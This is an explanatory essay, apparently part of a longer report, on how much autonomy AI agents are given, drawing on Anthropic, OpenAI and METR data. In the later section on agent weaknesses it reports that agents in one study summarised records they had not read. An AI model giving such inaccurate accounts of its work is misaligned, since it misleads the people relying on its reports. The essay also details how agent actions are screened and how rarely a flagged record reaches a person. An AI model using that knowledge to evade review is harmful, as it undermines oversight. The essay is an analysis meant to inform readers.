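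Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

That rise was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Users may have come to trust the agent or given it harder work. A long turn is weak evidence of initiative, since an agent can spend 45 minutes on a chore, and a faster model would finish the same chore sooner.

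Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

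The agent also handed decisions back to the user. When it stopped by itself, the most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11 per cent were to get approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A programming agent that lists two approaches and waits is briefly behaving like Karnofsky's tool.

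Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each action by the customers' agents. There were signs of human involvement in 73 per cent of actions overall, 87 per cent on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because hand-checking showed that Claude's labels sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample.

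Claude also scored autonomy from 1 to 10, but the scores mostly reflect whether a person is around and have little to do with initiative. Routine health checks on computer systems, which a timer starts, averaged 8.0. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, though its broad aim leaves far more to decide. Booking restaurants and making minor changes to code scored 3 or 4.

Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is easy to test, so people in law or medicine may be less willing to let AI act without close supervision. Anthropic also couldn't tell real use from tests, and had no way to know, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades took place.

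### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from its R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses "leads" differently from ordinary English, in which whoever leads a project usually has a say in what it is for. Its levels come from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far AI has taken over each one.

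| Level | Name | What the AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
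| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

When Claude leads a piece of work, a person has asked for it and will approve the result. Under this definition, the subscription service at the coffee shop would have counted as level 4 only if the owner had asked for one.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share at level 4 was below 1 per cent in February, while more than 90 per cent of the work in August was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5. Mint describes level 5 as the point where an AI could identify a problem, work out a solution, then build, test and deploy it with no human involvement. Epoch AI's definition requires only that the AI complete the task with little or no help, not that it find the problem. Under that definition, a company could reach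 level 5 on every task while people still chose all the tasks.

The figure of 26 per cent also combines very different kinds of work. If writing code for experiments were half of all the work, and Claude led 52 per cent of that half and none of the rest, the index would be 26 per cent even though Claude never decided which experiment to run. Epoch AI's list tries to separate the tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. A score for each of those tasks would be much more informative about initiative than the total.

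Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-produced work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the level, because a rater with a constant bias would still detect a large change. But the rise could be misleading if Anthropic changed the rating model or staff began to describe their work differently.

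People supervise this work mostly indirectly. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens every action beforehand, and that month it blocked about 21,000 out of a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A separate system flags around 100,000 records of agents' activity a week and passes about 50 to a person. Business Today reports that one or two in every 1,000 records are flagged. If both figures describe the same flags, a person sees roughly one in every one to two million records through this system.

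### Who chooses the research problems

Research is a good place to look for initiative because much of the job is finding questions worth asking. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company adds that "people still set our research priorities".

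The intern needs a lot of help even when the task is defined. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's October release of mathematical results is more impressive and harder to classify. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) accompanied 722 manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web reported that they include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects and a result about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero. OpenAI warned that results without computer-checkable proofs could contain errors.

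Mathematicians had posed both of these problems long before anyone trained the model. Hodge put forward his conjecture in 1950. But there are thousands of open problems, so someone or something had to select these. If OpenAI's staff assigned them, the model showed a great deal of initiative in means. If the staff told it to find open problems it could solve, the model selected them itself, which comes close to initiative in projects. Readers can't tell which happened from the number of manuscripts, but they could from the instructions that began each attempt.

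In an independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The test covered only two papers, and researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, though they also know best what a good answer would need.

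Models seem to be getting better at smaller choices, such as the next step in a project that somebody has already started. gentic.news reports a comparison in which Anthropic's best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. According to the same account, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and noticing when an approach is a dead end.

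In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that no system yet designs its own successor. The Decoder reports that the company believes it is on a path where people still control the direction as the work speeds up, and that human code review has become the new bottleneck there. Gwern predicts this bottleneck on economic grounds, and predicts that the company will then feel pressure to review less.

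### An outside check on a company's figures

Until November 2026 nearly all of these figures came from the companies. Then METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, though that estimate is also very uncertain.

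Most of that help came from AI working as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says human researchers remain in control, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". A company can therefore double its pace while using AI mostly as an assistant.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast.

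The assessment has a serious weakness. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR was also willing to contradict Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

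### What surveys ask

Surveys cover far more companies than METR could visit, but they usually record whether an organisation uses agents, not what it lets them decide. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with more than a billion dollars in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. A manager could truthfully report scaling agents whether those agents sort invoices or negotiate with suppliers.

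Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of people who build agents, in which Pan and colleagues found that the agents in use tend to be simple and supervised by a person.

A survey of workers' preferences supports the same conclusion. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,500 American workers how much human involvement they wanted in their jobs' tasks, on a five-level scale. In 47 of 104 occupations, the most commonly wanted level was the middle one, an equal partnership. The tasks came from existing job descriptions, so the answers don't show whether workers would welcome an agent that came up with new tasks. The survey also dates from early 2025, before most respondents could have worked with a capable agent, and opinions may have changed since.

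### Tasks, projects and goals

In these records, people mostly hand agents tasks, some of them very large. A request to write a compiler, one of Anthropic's examples of complex work, leaves thousands of decisions to the agent, but the person who asked will recognise the result. Examples of people handing over a project are harder to find. Trading cryptocurrency for profit and the business trials look like examples, but no agent in these records had the job of deciding what its owner should want.

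The records probably miss some unusual cases. To protect customers' privacy, Anthropic drops any group of actions that involves too few of them. An owner who gave an agent an unusual standing instruction, such as "do something interesting with this money", would not appear in the published data. Anthropic also sees each action by customers' agents separately, so an email to a supplier looks the same whether the owner or the agent thought of the venture.

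Agents that run all the time need more human attention than the word "autonomous" implies. An employee at Andon Market had to manage the agent that was her manager, and the AI Village's organiser had to tell agents to stop waiting around. In Anthropic's own use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is a large improvement, but an agent that needs three interventions per session is still far from one that people can leave alone.

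Some models also do less than people ask. The agents in *Read and Ignore* often summarised records they hadn't read, and Muse was inactive for most of its trial. In the Economic Index report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which gives users a sensible reason to keep requests short. These weaknesses keep people in charge for now, but they are a poor basis for promising that this will last, because developers are working hard to fix them.

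Anthropic could answer the question about tasks and goals more directly with data it already has. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. The company could classify the instructions in each session, count how many specify a particular result and how many give only an aim, and repeat the count every few months.
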